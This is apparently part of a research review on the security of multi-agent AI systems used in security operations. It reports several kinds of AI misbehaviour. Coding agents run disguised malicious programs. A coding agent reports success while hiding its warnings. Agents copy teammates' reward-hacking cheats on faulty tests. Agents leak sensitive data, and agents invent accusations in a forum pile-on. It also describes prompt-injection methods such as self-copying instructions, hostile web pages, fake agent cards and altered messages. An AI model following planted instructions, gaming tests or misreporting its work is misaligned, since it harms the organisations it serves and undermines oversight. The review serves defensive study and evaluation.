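In an earlier project called Agentjacking, Tenet sent false error reports containing harmless test code, and AI assistants at more than 100 organisations ran it, according to Hackread's *Agentjacking* (2026). Sentry responded by filtering the specific test text, which would not stop a reworded version. These were coding assistants rather than security agents, but the result is the best evidence here that the weakness exists outside laboratories.

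Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute (2026), a policy research group, tested a task closer to a security team's work. They added misleading documentation and a disguised malicious program to a copy of an open-source library, then asked Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to test its security. Both agents were in optional modes in which a classifier approves commands it rates as safe, and both ran the malicious program without asking the user.

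Milanov and Khlaaf wrote the text to fool Sonnet 4.6. According to The Hacker News (2026), it also fooled GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 without changes. These models sometimes detected that the program did not match its supposed source code but still ran the program. The researchers reported their work to Anthropic and OpenAI, although it falls outside both companies' formal disclosure programmes. The Hacker News article includes no reply from either company and reports no known use of the method by attackers.

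The AI Now Institute concludes that developers cannot fix the flaw in the model itself, and advises against using agents in cyber defence at all. Its experiment cannot support so broad a claim, because it shows only that one attack works on four models, and the institute reports no success rate. The theoretical case against perfect prevention is stronger. But imperfect prevention can still be useful, and Claude Code had stopped a cruder attempt by the maintainer of another library.

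### Why the rates differ, and how they apply to a SOC

Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran none of LogJack's planted commands in 160 trials, but it followed the planted text nine times out of ten in Tenet's test and ran AI Now's disguised program. A good score on one benchmark therefore does not reliably predict how the model will behave elsewhere.

One likely reason is the attackers' effort. Shah wrote the test items in advance and gave the same ones to every model. AI Now's researchers shaped their files around the safety checks they had seen Claude Code perform. Tenet also had one AI agent revise an attack against another, and each refusal revealed wording the target would accept. An attacker who adapts this way will usually do better than one who uses a fixed list. Pandey and Bhujang, Shah, and Pasquini and colleagues did not let the attacker learn from the model's answers. The surrounding software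 also differed, and nobody has tested the two explanations separately.

The rates may also not apply to newer models. Pandey and Bhujang built a simulated analyst from earlier research, and it predicted that direct orders would hide 92 per cent of malicious logs from an undefended classifier, but such orders hid none from the real model. Their 68 per cent rate for false authority could become outdated in the same way, as could the results for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Still, newer models may not be safe, since the same text fooled both Sonnet 4.6 and its successor in AI Now's tests.

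Only Pandey and Bhujang measured rates for SOC tasks, and they used artificial logs and a model without tools. Real pipelines shorten, reformat and discard fields before an agent sees them, which may or may not break hostile text. *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster by Seymour of Salesforce at the same DEF CON conference, catalogued the attacker-written fields that survive in a company's live log system and tested whether text in each one reached the agents and steered them. The abstract lists hidden detections, decoy investigations, blocked analysis and tool calls chosen by the attacker as possible effects, but gives no rates.

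### What a wrong verdict does to the next agent

If a triage agent wrongly closes an alert, the agents after it may never run. If it passes on a false summary, they investigate the wrong machine. If it recommends a harmful repair, a response agent with wider permissions may carry it out.

The next agent may also be less able to notice the attack. In LogJack, the two Claude models flagged most of the planted text because they could read it. If an agent receives only a clean summary, neither it nor a filter has any suspicious wording to find. Pasquini and colleagues saw agents support the false diagnosis with accurate details that the attacker had not supplied, such as the exact version of the server software. These details made the diagnosis more convincing to any person or agent that reviewed it.

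GhostJacking included one such hand-off. Sentry's own agent, Seer, read a false error report and adopted the attacker's remedy as its own finding. According to SC Media, the coding agent Cursor treated that finding as trusted and ran the malicious code. Tenet showed that the hand-off can work, but the published accounts give no success rate.

A system's design affects how much damage hostile text can do. Any one workflow in CORTEX can escalate an alert, so an attacker must fool every workflow that examines an intrusion to hide it, but only one to waste the team's time. In the system Cloudflare (2026) describes, fixed code collects the evidence separately from the agents' reasoning, and human analysts receive the recommendations. An analyst therefore sees a false recommendation before anyone acts on it, but may still accept it when busy.

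Most of these experiments evaluated only the first agent's output. Pasquini and colleagues note that a second agent may receive the diagnosis and carry out the repair, but they scored only the first agent's answer. To measure the effect on a chain of agents, researchers would have to give later agents correct and corrupted versions of the same report and compare their actions, with and without access to the original log.

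## Experiments on how instructions and errors spread between agents

*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) was an early test of whether hostile text can spread through a group of agents. It used an instruction that told each agent to do something harmful and to pass the whole instruction on to the next agent. Researchers have since tested attacks that don't rely on agents copying the instruction, and have seen bad practice spread without an outside attacker.

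### An instruction that copies itself

The first agent in Lee and Tiwari's chain read an email, a PDF or a web page. Later agents planned, summarised, edited and wrote the answer. All the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. For comparison, Lee and Tiwari also used a version of the instruction without the self-copying part.

When every GPT-4o agent could read the full message history, attacks involving scams, malware links and false content succeeded about 14 per cent more often with copying than without it. When agents saw only part of the history, the version without copying rarely got past the second agent. The copying version still worked, though about 20 per cent less often than with the full history.

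Stealing data was harder because three agents had to cooperate: one to read the hostile document, one to fetch the records and one to write code that sent them out. In chains of more than three agents with a shared history, the simpler version did better, probably because the other version also required each agent to copy a long instruction correctly.

Lee and Tiwari also simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents that talked in random pairs, with one agent carrying the instruction at the start. The instruction reached all 10 agents in 4.7 turns on average, and all 50 in about 10.7. If each agent talks to one other per turn, the number of carriers can at most double, so 10 agents need at least four turns and 50 need at least six. The spread took less than twice that long in both cases. However, the instruction had to raise its own position in the ranking that determined which memories an agent recalled.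 Without that feature, it died out after about three turns.

Both models are long out of date, so the success rates are mainly of historical interest. The experiment also had no single-agent version, so it shows what copying adds to an attack on a group, but not whether a group is easier to attack than one agent with the same tools.

### Harmful code and altered messages

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) tested three open-source frameworks for building groups of agents. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and on the Pro and Flash versions of Google's Gemini 1.5. One framework, Crew AI, worked only with the OpenAI models. In the main test, a user asked the system to look at a web page containing hostile content that imitated the status information agents use to coordinate. An attack counted as successful if the system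 tried to run a program that would give the attacker control of the computer.

| Framework and orchestration | Hostile web page | Earlier prompt injections | Open request from the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 0% | 26% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 64% | not tested | 1% |
| AutoGen, fixed order | 58% | 1% | 6% |
| Crew AI | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| MetaGPT | 45% | 0% | 50% |

These are rough averages across models. Simple averages of the paper's per-model figures for AutoGen are higher, at 67 to 77 per cent.

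The last column shows what happened when a user openly asked for the harmful program. Nearly all the successes there came from the Gemini models. GPT-4o never ran the program, and GPT-4o-mini ran it 6 per cent of the time. In the three AutoGen designs, however, the attack from the web page succeeded against GPT-4o in 58 to 73 per cent of trials and against GPT-4o-mini in 88 to 100 per cent. Refusing users' direct requests gave these models little protection when the same action looked like a routine step in the group's work.

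The near-zero results for earlier prompt injections show only that the new text worked better than the old text on the same groups of agents, because Triedman and colleagues did not run the single-agent control that Yang and colleagues recommend.

Some failures in the logs depended on having several agents. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent recognised the program as malicious and wrote warnings beside it, but reported success to the orchestrator, which then ordered it to run the code. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write the harmful program, so the file-reading agent wrote one instead and a third agent ran it. These are anecdotes, without a measured rate.

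In *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks*, He, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested an attacker who could read and alter the messages sent to one agent but controlled none of the agents. The agents ran on GPT-4o in two frameworks, AutoGen and Camel, and worked on exam questions and programming problems. The attacker tried either to make the system refuse to help or to cause a specific change, such as a wrong answer or an unwanted function in the code. The attack succeeded more than 40 per cent of the time in all 64 combinations of framework, task, goal and layout.

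Discussion between agents protected against some attacks but not others. In AutoGen, the attacker changed the answers to biology questions 93 per cent of the time when the agents formed a chain, but only 44 per cent when all of them could talk to one another. The attacker got unwanted code into programs 95 per cent of the time in the chain and 96 per cent when all the agents could talk. He and colleagues suggest that agents notice a wrong answer but miss an extra function because the program still does what the user asked. A false detail in an otherwise accurate incident report is probably more like the extra function, and so harder to notice.

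The rate for biology answers rose from 44 to 95 per cent when the attacker altered messages to the last agent to speak instead of the second, because no agent was left to object.

He and colleagues then attacked two ready-made systems for writing software. The attack succeeded 76 to 100 per cent of the time against MetaGPT, which passes work down a chain. In ChatDev, it succeeded 45 to 69 per cent of the time through the technical chief or the programmer, and never through the chief executive or the product chief. ChatDev fixes the goal and output of each phase, and those two agents take no part in the coding. The attack failed through them because their roles were narrow, and there is no sign that they scrutinised messages more closely than the other agents did.

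This study has no single-agent control either. Encryption and proof of identity would also keep most attackers out of the position He and colleagues assume. The rates measure the damage a corrupted message can do, not how often an attacker could corrupt one.

### Tests of agent protocols

Newer tests cover attackers who follow the protocol's rules. In *A2ASecBench*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) ran six attacks on the A2A project's demonstration systems for travel, healthcare and finance, and several succeeded every time. The attacks included fake agent cards, agents with undeclared abilities, tasks that never finish, and output files that run code in the user's browser.

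These results mostly describe the defaults, because demonstration systems show how a protocol works and a company would normally add safeguards before using one. The fake-card test was also hard to pass, since the agent had to pick the one genuine card out of eleven and random choice would fail 91 per cent of the time. Two of the six attacks tie up a service and do not spread anything between agents.

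*Agent-Canary-Mas* (Liu, Gai and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2026 and followed each attack to the end of the task. It used 975 pairs of tasks, written for A2A and two other protocols. The tasks in each pair were identical except that in one, a legitimate participant misused something it was allowed to control, such as its own description. In one finance task, a coordinator has to find out whether a batch of payments has approval, and a dishonest service describes itself in a way meant to make the coordinator choose it as the source. If the coordinator does, the attack has succeeded locally. The agent that handles the payments may then accept the false approval, or check it against the records and hold the batch.

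The local success rate was often 90 per cent or higher. The share of local successes that harmed the task ranged from 7.1 to 100 per cent, depending on the protocol, the kind of attack and the model. In A2A, 73 to 92 per cent of local successes harmed the task for four of the five kinds of attack. Attacks that sent information to the wrong recipient were the least likely to cause harm, and false claims of authority in a message were the most likely.

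A benchmark that tests only the first agent can therefore overstate the harm by a little or a lot. Liu and colleagues also used the model under test to judge the less clear-cut outcomes, so a model that failed to detect an attack may also have missed the damage.

Success rates are lower in some other tests. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports that 14 kinds of attack on a six-agent system succeeded 31.2 per cent of the time before defences were added. That figure and the ones above cover different mixtures of attacks, so the difference in rates does not show that one system is safer than another.

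### Spread without an attacker

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) examines how cheating spreads among agents that work together. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents on six commercial models. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the test as faulty. Its instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test, and Vaid counted doing so as cheating. In most experiments, the agents could also read a record of their teammates' code, usually marked as accepted or rejected.

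When agents running on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. The rate was 94 per cent among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat and 4 per cent among agents that saw only honest work.

Copying does not explain the whole rise from 7 to 94 per cent. The team instructions included a sentence saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted. With that sentence, 33 per cent of team agents cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. A later experiment gives a cleaner comparison, because it varied the number of accepted cheats in the record:

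| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. With an accepted cheat in view, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents on gpt-5.6-luna, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents stayed honest. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three further rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Vaid controlled only the first cheater's position, so this comparison is weaker evidence of copying than the team experiments, in which Vaid controlled the record itself.

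In the networks, the habit did not carry over to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate test within one continuous conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. The influence seems to come mainly from text still in an agent's context. If so, a system such as CORTEX, which starts each alert with a clean context, should carry less of it from one alert to the next.

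All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with a test that an agent could not pass honestly. A comparable case in a SOC might be a triage agent that closes alerts without looking up the evidence, while the ticket system marks them as resolved. Other agents could then imitate those tickets. This is plausible, but Vaid's experiments do not test it.

Unintentional errors can also carry over from one step to the next. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, a study from October 2026, measured the effect of having a model review a verdict in the same context that produced it. GPT-4.1 investigated 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from attacks. The study compared five ways of organising the work, two of which included such a review.

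| Review method | Verdicts changed | Wrong verdicts fixed | Right verdicts broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticise and revise (Self-Refine) | 95 | 16 | 79 |
| Ask and answer checking questions (Chain-of-Verification) | 157 | 25 | 132 |

The Self-Refine review raised the number of false alarms from 8 to 65, while the Chain-of-Verification review cut the number of attacks caught from 121 to 67. In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 changes, the model had retrieved no new record, so it was mostly reinterpreting evidence it already had.

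In both methods, one model reviewed its own work, so the results are indirect evidence about groups of agents. They are still relevant to triage systems whose agents share one context, because a second agent starts from the first one's reasoning, much as the reviewing model did.

### Whether stronger models resist better

Lee and Tiwari's attack succeeded more often on GPT-4o than on the weaker GPT-3.5, which tended to garble the instruction or do nothing. Lee and Tiwari nevertheless describe GPT-4o as better at recognising attacks, saying it ignored 66 per cent of the self-copying ones, compared with 9 per cent for GPT-3.5. But those percentages come from a breakdown of why attacks failed, and they appear to be shares of the failures. If so, they do not show that GPT-4o resisted more attacks overall.

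He et al. compared several GPT versions and found that groups of agents resisted attacks better when they ran on a stronger model. The attacker was also more successful with a stronger model, so the defender may gain nothing if both sides upgrade.

Newer models were not consistently safer. In the A2A results for those four kinds of attack, GPT-5.6 Terra, GLM-5.2 and MiniMax-M3 were within three percentage points of one another in both local success and later harm. Vaid's experiments found large differences between models. There, gpt-5.6-luna copied a single accepted cheat more often than the older gpt-4.1, while gpt-5.6-terra copied it less often. Vaid also cites a 2026 study by Hu and others in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the good result for Claude Opus 5.5 may not extend to other Claude models or other tasks.

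### How a message loses its source

Many of these results could have occurred because the receiving agent treats another agent's message as if someone had already checked it, and because the message no longer shows where its content came from.

In the Lisbon case, suppose the browser string contains a false claim that the IT department approved the login. In the raw log, the claim sits in a field that any outsider can fill in, and a careful reader would ignore it. The evidence-gathering agent then summarises eleven rows of logins in two sentences and states in one of them that IT approved the login. The coordinating agent receives this as a statement of fact from an approved sender. It would have to check the log to find that the only source was the person logging in.

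Triedman and colleagues describe the first agent in their attack as laundering the attacker's request, which reaches the orchestrator as the output of a trusted agent. The same problem occurred in reverse when the orchestrator received their coding agent's report of success without its warnings.

Vaid's experiments support part of the explanation. When the record presented a cheat as a teammate's work, 84 of 84 agents copied it, against 72 of 84 when the record presented the same cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 per cent, so apparent approval matters, but most agents still copied the cheat. In another test, crediting cheating code to an accepted teammate made no difference compared with leaving it unnamed. Vaid suggests that the record also supplies a method that works, which an agent may use whoever wrote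 it.

Lee and Tiwari put the name of the sending agent in front of each message, but this alone reduced the attack's success by only 5 per cent. The risk depends on who first wrote the text, and the name shows only which agent handled it last.

The loss also makes harmful runs harder to investigate. Liu and colleagues gave a model the records of such runs and asked it to identify the agent responsible. Its score fell if it missed a responsible agent or blamed the wrong one. The model scored 29.7 per cent with the protocols' own logs and 95.5 per cent with records that also linked each message to the agent that used it and to what happened next. This extra information existed while the system was running, but the standard logs did not keep it.

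None of these experiments changed only the summary, so it is still unknown how much of the spread comes from summarising and how much from agents trusting whatever they read.

### Whether a second agent acts as a check

Designers often add agents to catch other agents' mistakes, and this sometimes works. The October 2026 triage study also built a system in which one agent proposes a verdict, a second challenges it without seeing the first one's private reasoning, and a third, the Judge, decides based on the evidence. The Judge overturned 31 of 1,247 proposed verdicts, and all 31 reversals were correct. The system missed 3.1 per cent of attacks, compared with 40.4 per cent for the best of the five simpler methods.

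The extra agents do not account for all of that improvement. On a subset of 300 alerts, the researchers removed one role at a time and compared F1 scores, which combine the share of attacks caught with the share of escalations that were justified (1 is perfect). The full system scored 0.952 and the first agent alone scored 0.917, a difference that could be due to chance. Removing the challenger made almost no difference. Removing the Judge and letting the challenger decide lowered the score to 0.895, a measurable drop. Letting a second agent make the final decision therefore worked no better than using the first agent alone, and perhaps slightly worse.

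In all 31 of the Judge's corrections, the first agent wanted to escalate a harmless alert and the Judge closed it. An intruder who plants text in a log usually wants the agents to dismiss a real attack, and the Judge never corrected that mistake. In a second set of alerts, the first agent searched too narrowly and found only the original alert, and all three agents agreed to dismiss a real attack.

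Agreement of that kind adds little evidence when the agents share a model or sources. For example, if three agents read the same faulty summary, their agreement is closer to one independent report than to three.

Vaid tested an AI reviewer that read each program and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The rejected cheats stayed in the record, where other agents could read them. Of the agents that then saw the cheats, 34 per cent also cheated, although nearly all the cheats were labelled "rejected". A SOC that blocks a suspect report might have the same problem if the text stays in shared memory.

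Warnings from honest agents helped more, if they came in time. In one of Vaid's team experiments, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning that named the faulty test and the rule cut this to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. But once the record had marked the cheat as accepted, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20 per cent when the cheat had no label. An agent's objection may therefore have much less influence after the system has recorded a verdict than before.

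## Measurements of how much data agents reveal to one another

An agent can share too much information even without an attacker's involvement. Researchers measure this excess by defining the minimum information the receiving agent needs for its task, then counting what the sender shared beyond it.

### Counting the excess

In a hypothetical case, a triage agent finds malware on a laptop and asks a response agent to disconnect it from the network. The incident record has ten fields. The response agent needs three of them, but the triage agent sends seven.

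| Field | Needed | Sent | Sent through a field filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident number | yes | yes | yes |
| Device name | yes | yes | yes |
| Verdict | yes | yes | yes |
| Employee's name | no | yes | no |
| Employee's mobile number | no | yes | no |
| Command line that raised the alert | no | yes | no |
| Analyst's notes | no | yes | no |
| Employee's home address | no | no | no |
| Recovery key for the laptop's disk | no | no | no |
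| Employee's earlier incidents | no | no | no |

Four of the seven fields the triage agent sent, or 57 per cent, were not needed. A filter that passes only the three needed fields would remove those four, including the command line, where an intruder could have planted text. It would not catch an employee's name written into the verdict, unless the verdict were limited to a few fixed words.

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, define an over-exposure rate:

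over-exposure rate = exchanges whose final output goes beyond the minimum ÷ all exchanges

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) uses a similar rule. Each task has a list of sensitive fields and a smaller allowed set, and a run counts as a leak if any field outside the allowed set appears, even in paraphrase. Both measures count the laptop case as one over-exposure, and would still do so if the triage agent had sent one extra field or all seven.

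*Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) measures disclosure by counting fields. Completeness is the share of the needed fields that the sender reveals, and the leakage rate is the share of the inappropriate fields that it reveals. In the laptop case, the sender reveals all the needed fields and four of the seven inappropriate ones, so completeness is 100 per cent and the leakage rate is 57 per cent.

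The two kinds of measure can give very different numbers for the same behaviour. If an agent has an independent 4.7 per cent chance of revealing each of 26 forbidden fields, it reveals at least one in 71 per cent of runs. Both the field count and the 4.7 per cent rate are plausible. A typical AgentLeak task has about 26 forbidden fields, and 4.7 per cent was the average leakage rate of the model that shared the most needed information in Sharma and colleagues' tests.

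### Trust between agents

Xu and colleagues paired an agent that held secrets with one that asked it for help, in 19 invented scenarios about company work, deep-sea archaeology and a Mars colony. They set the first agent's trust in the second to low, default or high. In one scenario, for instance, a manager's instructions say either that he doesn't trust an employee at all or that he trusts him very much. The agents had no tools, network access or memory of earlier runs. The researchers collected 1,488 exchanges across four models and three frameworks. These are the over-exposure rates in their main framework, AgentScope:

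| Model | Low trust | Default | High trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5% | 22% | 71% |
| Qwen | 13% | 37% | 56% |
| DeepSeek | 12% | 42% | 50% |
| GPT | 5% | 34% | 41% |

The rate also depended on the framework. With DeepSeek in AutoGen, it was 38 per cent at low trust and 56 per cent at high trust, so telling an agent to be suspicious was a weak safeguard in that setup.

Some of these over-exposures are debatable. The strictest version of the measure sets the minimum necessary disclosure at zero, so sharing any sensitive item counts as over-exposure. In one scenario, a warehouse is on fire and the manager can't move the gold alone. Giving the door code to a trusted employee would count against the agent, although many human managers would do the same.

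Xu and colleagues also report that trust makes agents more successful at their tasks. However, the success figures they give for Llama are identical to its over-exposure rates, and the chart they cite plots over-exposure. The study is therefore good evidence that stated trust makes agents reveal more data, but poor evidence that it improves their success at tasks.

Urgent or out-of-scope requests led agents to over-expose data in 41 per cent of exchanges, compared with 20 per cent for impersonation attempts, which the agents recognised more easily. This result bears directly on incident response because much of what agents ask one another during an intrusion is both urgent and unplanned.

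The researchers tried two defences: splitting each secret among several agents, and adding a guardian agent that checks replies. At high trust, each defence cut Llama's rate from 71 per cent to below 40 and DeepSeek's from 50 to about 40. At low trust, splitting gave slightly worse results, partly because the measure counted the extra messages as exposure. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (2026) criticises both defences for working around the trust level without changing how a system computes it.

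### Internal messages and final answers

El Yagoubi and colleagues describe a scheduling agent that returned an appointment confirmation with no leaked data but sent the patient's complete medical record to a second agent. A check on the final answer would have missed this leak. Such checks often miss leaks because the last agent writes the final answer for a person and leaves out most of what the agents told one another.

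AgentLeak measures how often agents reveal sensitive data that their task does not require. It has 1,000 scenarios, split equally between healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. The median scenario has 29 sensitive fields, of which the task needs three. Two experts in the relevant profession rated every field, and the benchmark allowed a field only if both thought it at least probably necessary. Each of five models, all since superseded, ran every scenario twice, once as a single agent and once as a coordinator with one worker, which gave 4,979 usable pairs of runs.

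In the two-agent runs, messages between the agents leaked data in 68.8 per cent of runs, shared memory in 46.7 per cent and final answers in 27.2 per cent. Final answers leaked in 43.2 per cent of the single-agent runs, so a check of final answers alone would miss the internal leaks and suggest that adding an agent had improved privacy. Messages leaked more often than final answers with every model, from 28 per cent compared with 3 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 96 per cent compared with 48 per cent for Mistral Large.

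Checks on the final answer missed a leak in 41.7 per cent of all runs, or about 60 per cent of the runs that leaked anywhere. The paper's best-known claim, that these checks miss 41.7 per cent of violations, understates the problem because it uses the share of all runs.

The size of the message leak is less certain than its direction. In a smaller test of four frameworks without attacks, messages leaked in only 28 to 35 per cent of runs. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute the difference to the attacks in the main test, but messages also leaked in 69.3 per cent of that test's runs without an attack, so something else about the set-up must have caused it.

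El Yagoubi and colleagues say that the leaks they count are failures to minimise data, not breaches, and that outsiders never see most of them. The harm comes later, if an intruder takes over one of the agents or reads its logs. Leaks through calls to outside tools are more serious. In a sample of 100 scenarios per model, agents put sensitive data into such calls 62 to 86 per cent of the time.

Agents may also leak more data when the recipient is described as another AI agent. *The Interlocutor Effect* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) kept the data and the privacy policy fixed and changed only the description of the recipient. Across four models, 83.3 per cent of plain-text replies to a human leaked data, compared with 94.8 per cent of replies to an AI agent. Both rates are high because many of the requests used pressure or deception; a gentler test gave a rate of 12 per cent.

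In a follow-up test, GPT-4o revealed an average of 4.2 data fields to an ordinary user, 4.8 to a human engineer and 5.0 to an agent. The last two figures are too close to tell apart, so a technical setting may matter more than whether the recipient is a machine. A similar follow-up on Llama 3.3 found no reliable effect. When the models had to reply in a structured data format, the difference between how much they revealed to humans and to agents almost disappeared.

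### Newer models and larger groups

*When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (Ogundoyin and Ikram, 2026) adds agents to 485 of AgentLeak's scenarios, in groups of four to ten with different layouts. Its main measure is the share of scenarios in which a protected value reaches one of the added agents.

| Model | Value reached an added agent |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 57–66% |
| Qwen3-32B | 35–50% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21–24% |
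| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9–12% |

The ranges cover the different layouts. The researchers treated every added agent as unauthorised, so the rates measure how far data travels, not whether a particular agent had a use for it. With Qwen3, larger groups were no more likely to have at least one leak, which occurred in 61 to 63 per cent of scenarios whatever the layout, but the data reached more recipients. Groups of ten agents in direct contact were no worse than groups of four.

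Gemini's rate was low overall but varied by kind of data. In one layout it almost never forwarded identifiers such as phone or account numbers, but it forwarded internal notes in 36 per cent of cases. Incident records contain a good deal of text similar to these notes.

How agents share information probably matters as much as which model they run on. In a hierarchy built with AutoGen, where agents pass messages along, a value reached an added agent in 34 per cent of runs when one had direct contact with the source, and in 3 per cent when the value had to go through an intermediary. In LangGraph, where later agents can read a shared state, the corresponding figures were 56 and 60 per cent. Ogundoyin and Ikram caution that other differences between the frameworks could contribute. If shared state is the reason, this is a concern for SOCs, because most multi-agent triage systems work from one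 shared context.

### Fragments that add up to a secret

All these measures check each message for a forbidden field, so they miss the mosaic effect, in which someone infers a secret by combining messages that don't individually contain it. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) gives an example with three agents. One holds the name for each customer number, another holds each customer's purchases, and the third holds insurance claims. Someone who questions all three can join their answers by customer number and work out that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, is monitoring himself for one.

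In 119 scenarios of this kind, agents that only reasoned step by step before answering revealed the secret in more than 60 per cent of cases. This rate is close to a worst case, because the researchers gave the questioner a correct plan of what to ask.

Ogundoyin and Ikram looked for the same effect in ordinary traffic between agents and found none. They made 179,098 checks on single channels, pairs of channels and pairs of agents that had not disclosed the protected value. A judging model flagged 550 possible reconstructions, and the researchers rejected all of them on inspection. This is compatible with the result from Patil and colleagues, who built data that fitted together and supplied someone who knew how to combine it. In ordinary traffic, the right fragments may seldom end up in the same place. The situation Patil and colleagues built is a greater concern for a SOC than for most offices,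 because a SOC's records share device names, account names and times, and an intruder who controls one agent can choose the questions it asks.

### The cost of withholding context

The argument for sharing widely is that investigators miss attacks when they lack context. In the Lisbon case, if a filter had passed only times and cities, the coordinating agent would have seen an impossible journey and raised a false alarm. An attack can also hide in a field that nobody thought necessary to share. The minimum data needed to book an appointment is easy to specify in advance, but an investigator often learns which field mattered only after reading it.

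This argument rests mostly on reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues warn that splitting work between agents can leave a later agent without the security checks an earlier one relied on. Yang and colleagues note that a monitor with a wider view can detect more, but also gathers sensitive data in one place. The closest experimental evidence comes from the October 2026 triage study, in which all three agents dismissed an attack. In that case, however, the context was missing because the first agent had failed to look for it, not because a filter had withheld it.

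Restricting what agents share has reduced task success in other kinds of work. When El Yagoubi and colleagues filtered messages and shared memory in 120 scenarios, internal leaks fell from 31.5 to 2.4 per cent and task success fell from 78.6 to 73.9 per cent. When they banned agents from sharing any sensitive data in 50 other scenarios, task success dropped to between 35 and 65 per cent.

Patil and colleagues told agents to consider what a questioner might be trying to learn. The agents then blocked 89 to 97 per cent of harmful queries, but they succeeded on only 53 to 62 per cent of legitimate tasks, compared with 65 to 76 per cent under lighter defences. When the agents shared what they had been asked and voted on each query, they blocked nearly as many harmful queries and succeeded on 66 to 70 per cent of legitimate tasks.

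Ogundoyin and Ikram tested a filter that takes each message's recipient into account. It let through 94 per cent of the authorised disclosures, compared with 21 per cent for a filter that redacted everything sensitive. Leakage was about the same, at 29 per cent and 28 per cent respectively, and nearly all the leaks that remained with the recipient-aware filter were values it had failed to detect. However, the authorised disclosures came from only 10 of the 405 test scenarios, and the researchers did not measure task success.

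Choosing a model that leaks less may also mean that it shares less of the information a task needs. Sharma and colleagues tested seven small open-weight models and found that those that shared more of the needed information also leaked more. The model that shared the most revealed 46 per cent of the needed attributes and 4.7 per cent of the inappropriate ones, while Llama 3.1 8B revealed 25 and 0.8 per cent. Leakage also increased in longer conversations and was up to three times as high after six turns as after one.

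None of these experiments counted missed attacks, and their data come mainly from offices, hospitals, banks and law firms. AgentLeak's corporate scenarios include incident response, but the paper gives no separate result for it, so applying any of these rates to a SOC is an inference. Leaks that a check of the final answer would miss occurred in 62 per cent of AgentLeak's healthcare runs and 25 per cent of its corporate runs, so the kind of data clearly matters. The rate for security records could be higher or lower than both. Many fields in these records are technical and reveal little about anyone, but a single command line may contain a working password.

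## Red-team exercises in running networks of agents

Most benchmarks test an agent on a single task, starting with an empty memory. Agents in daily use keep notes for weeks, work for different people and deal with the same agents repeatedly. A red team, meaning people or systems authorised to attack something to find its weaknesses, can test agents under these conditions by attacking a network that is already running.

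Running networks of agents give attackers openings that benchmarks leave out. An instruction saved in an agent's memory can take effect days later. An agent with a good reputation can make a false claim believable. If every agent has a different owner, no owner sees the whole exchange. Long interaction also gives attackers time to adapt and lets habits pass from one agent to another. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a 2026 post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson argues that safety often does not carry over from single agents to groups. He found almost no tests of groups in the reports that developers publish with new models.

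### Attacks on Microsoft's network

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on an internal platform with more than 100 agents. Each agent acted for a human owner and ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or a variant of GPT-5. A timer activated each agent every few minutes, so it could act without a prompt from its owner. The agents posted on a shared forum, sent direct messages, arranged meetings and traded goods. They also voted on one another's posts, and an agent with a low score lost access to some tools. By the time of the tests, the agents had built up reputations and weeks of conversations.

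The first attack was a single message that asked the recipient to hand over private data and pass the message on. All six agents in the test group did both, so the attacker collected wallet data from each of them without sending anything else. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. This used over 100 model calls, which were billed to the agents' owners.

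All six agents complied, but the group was too small for the result to be conclusive. If each agent had an independent 61 per cent chance of complying, all six would still comply about one time in twenty. Microsoft Research also doesn't report how many other messages the red team tried.

In the second attack, the red team manipulated one agent into posting a false claim that another was behaving suspiciously, then nudged a few more agents to upvote the post and comment on it. Forty-two agents wrote 299 comments, 108 of them by the agent that posted the claim. Some agents invented supporting details, for example that the target had been "probing for access permissions". An agent that called the thread "a vibes-based witch hunt" received more downvotes than upvotes. It is hard to tell how much of this was spontaneous without knowing how many of the 42 agents the red team nudged.

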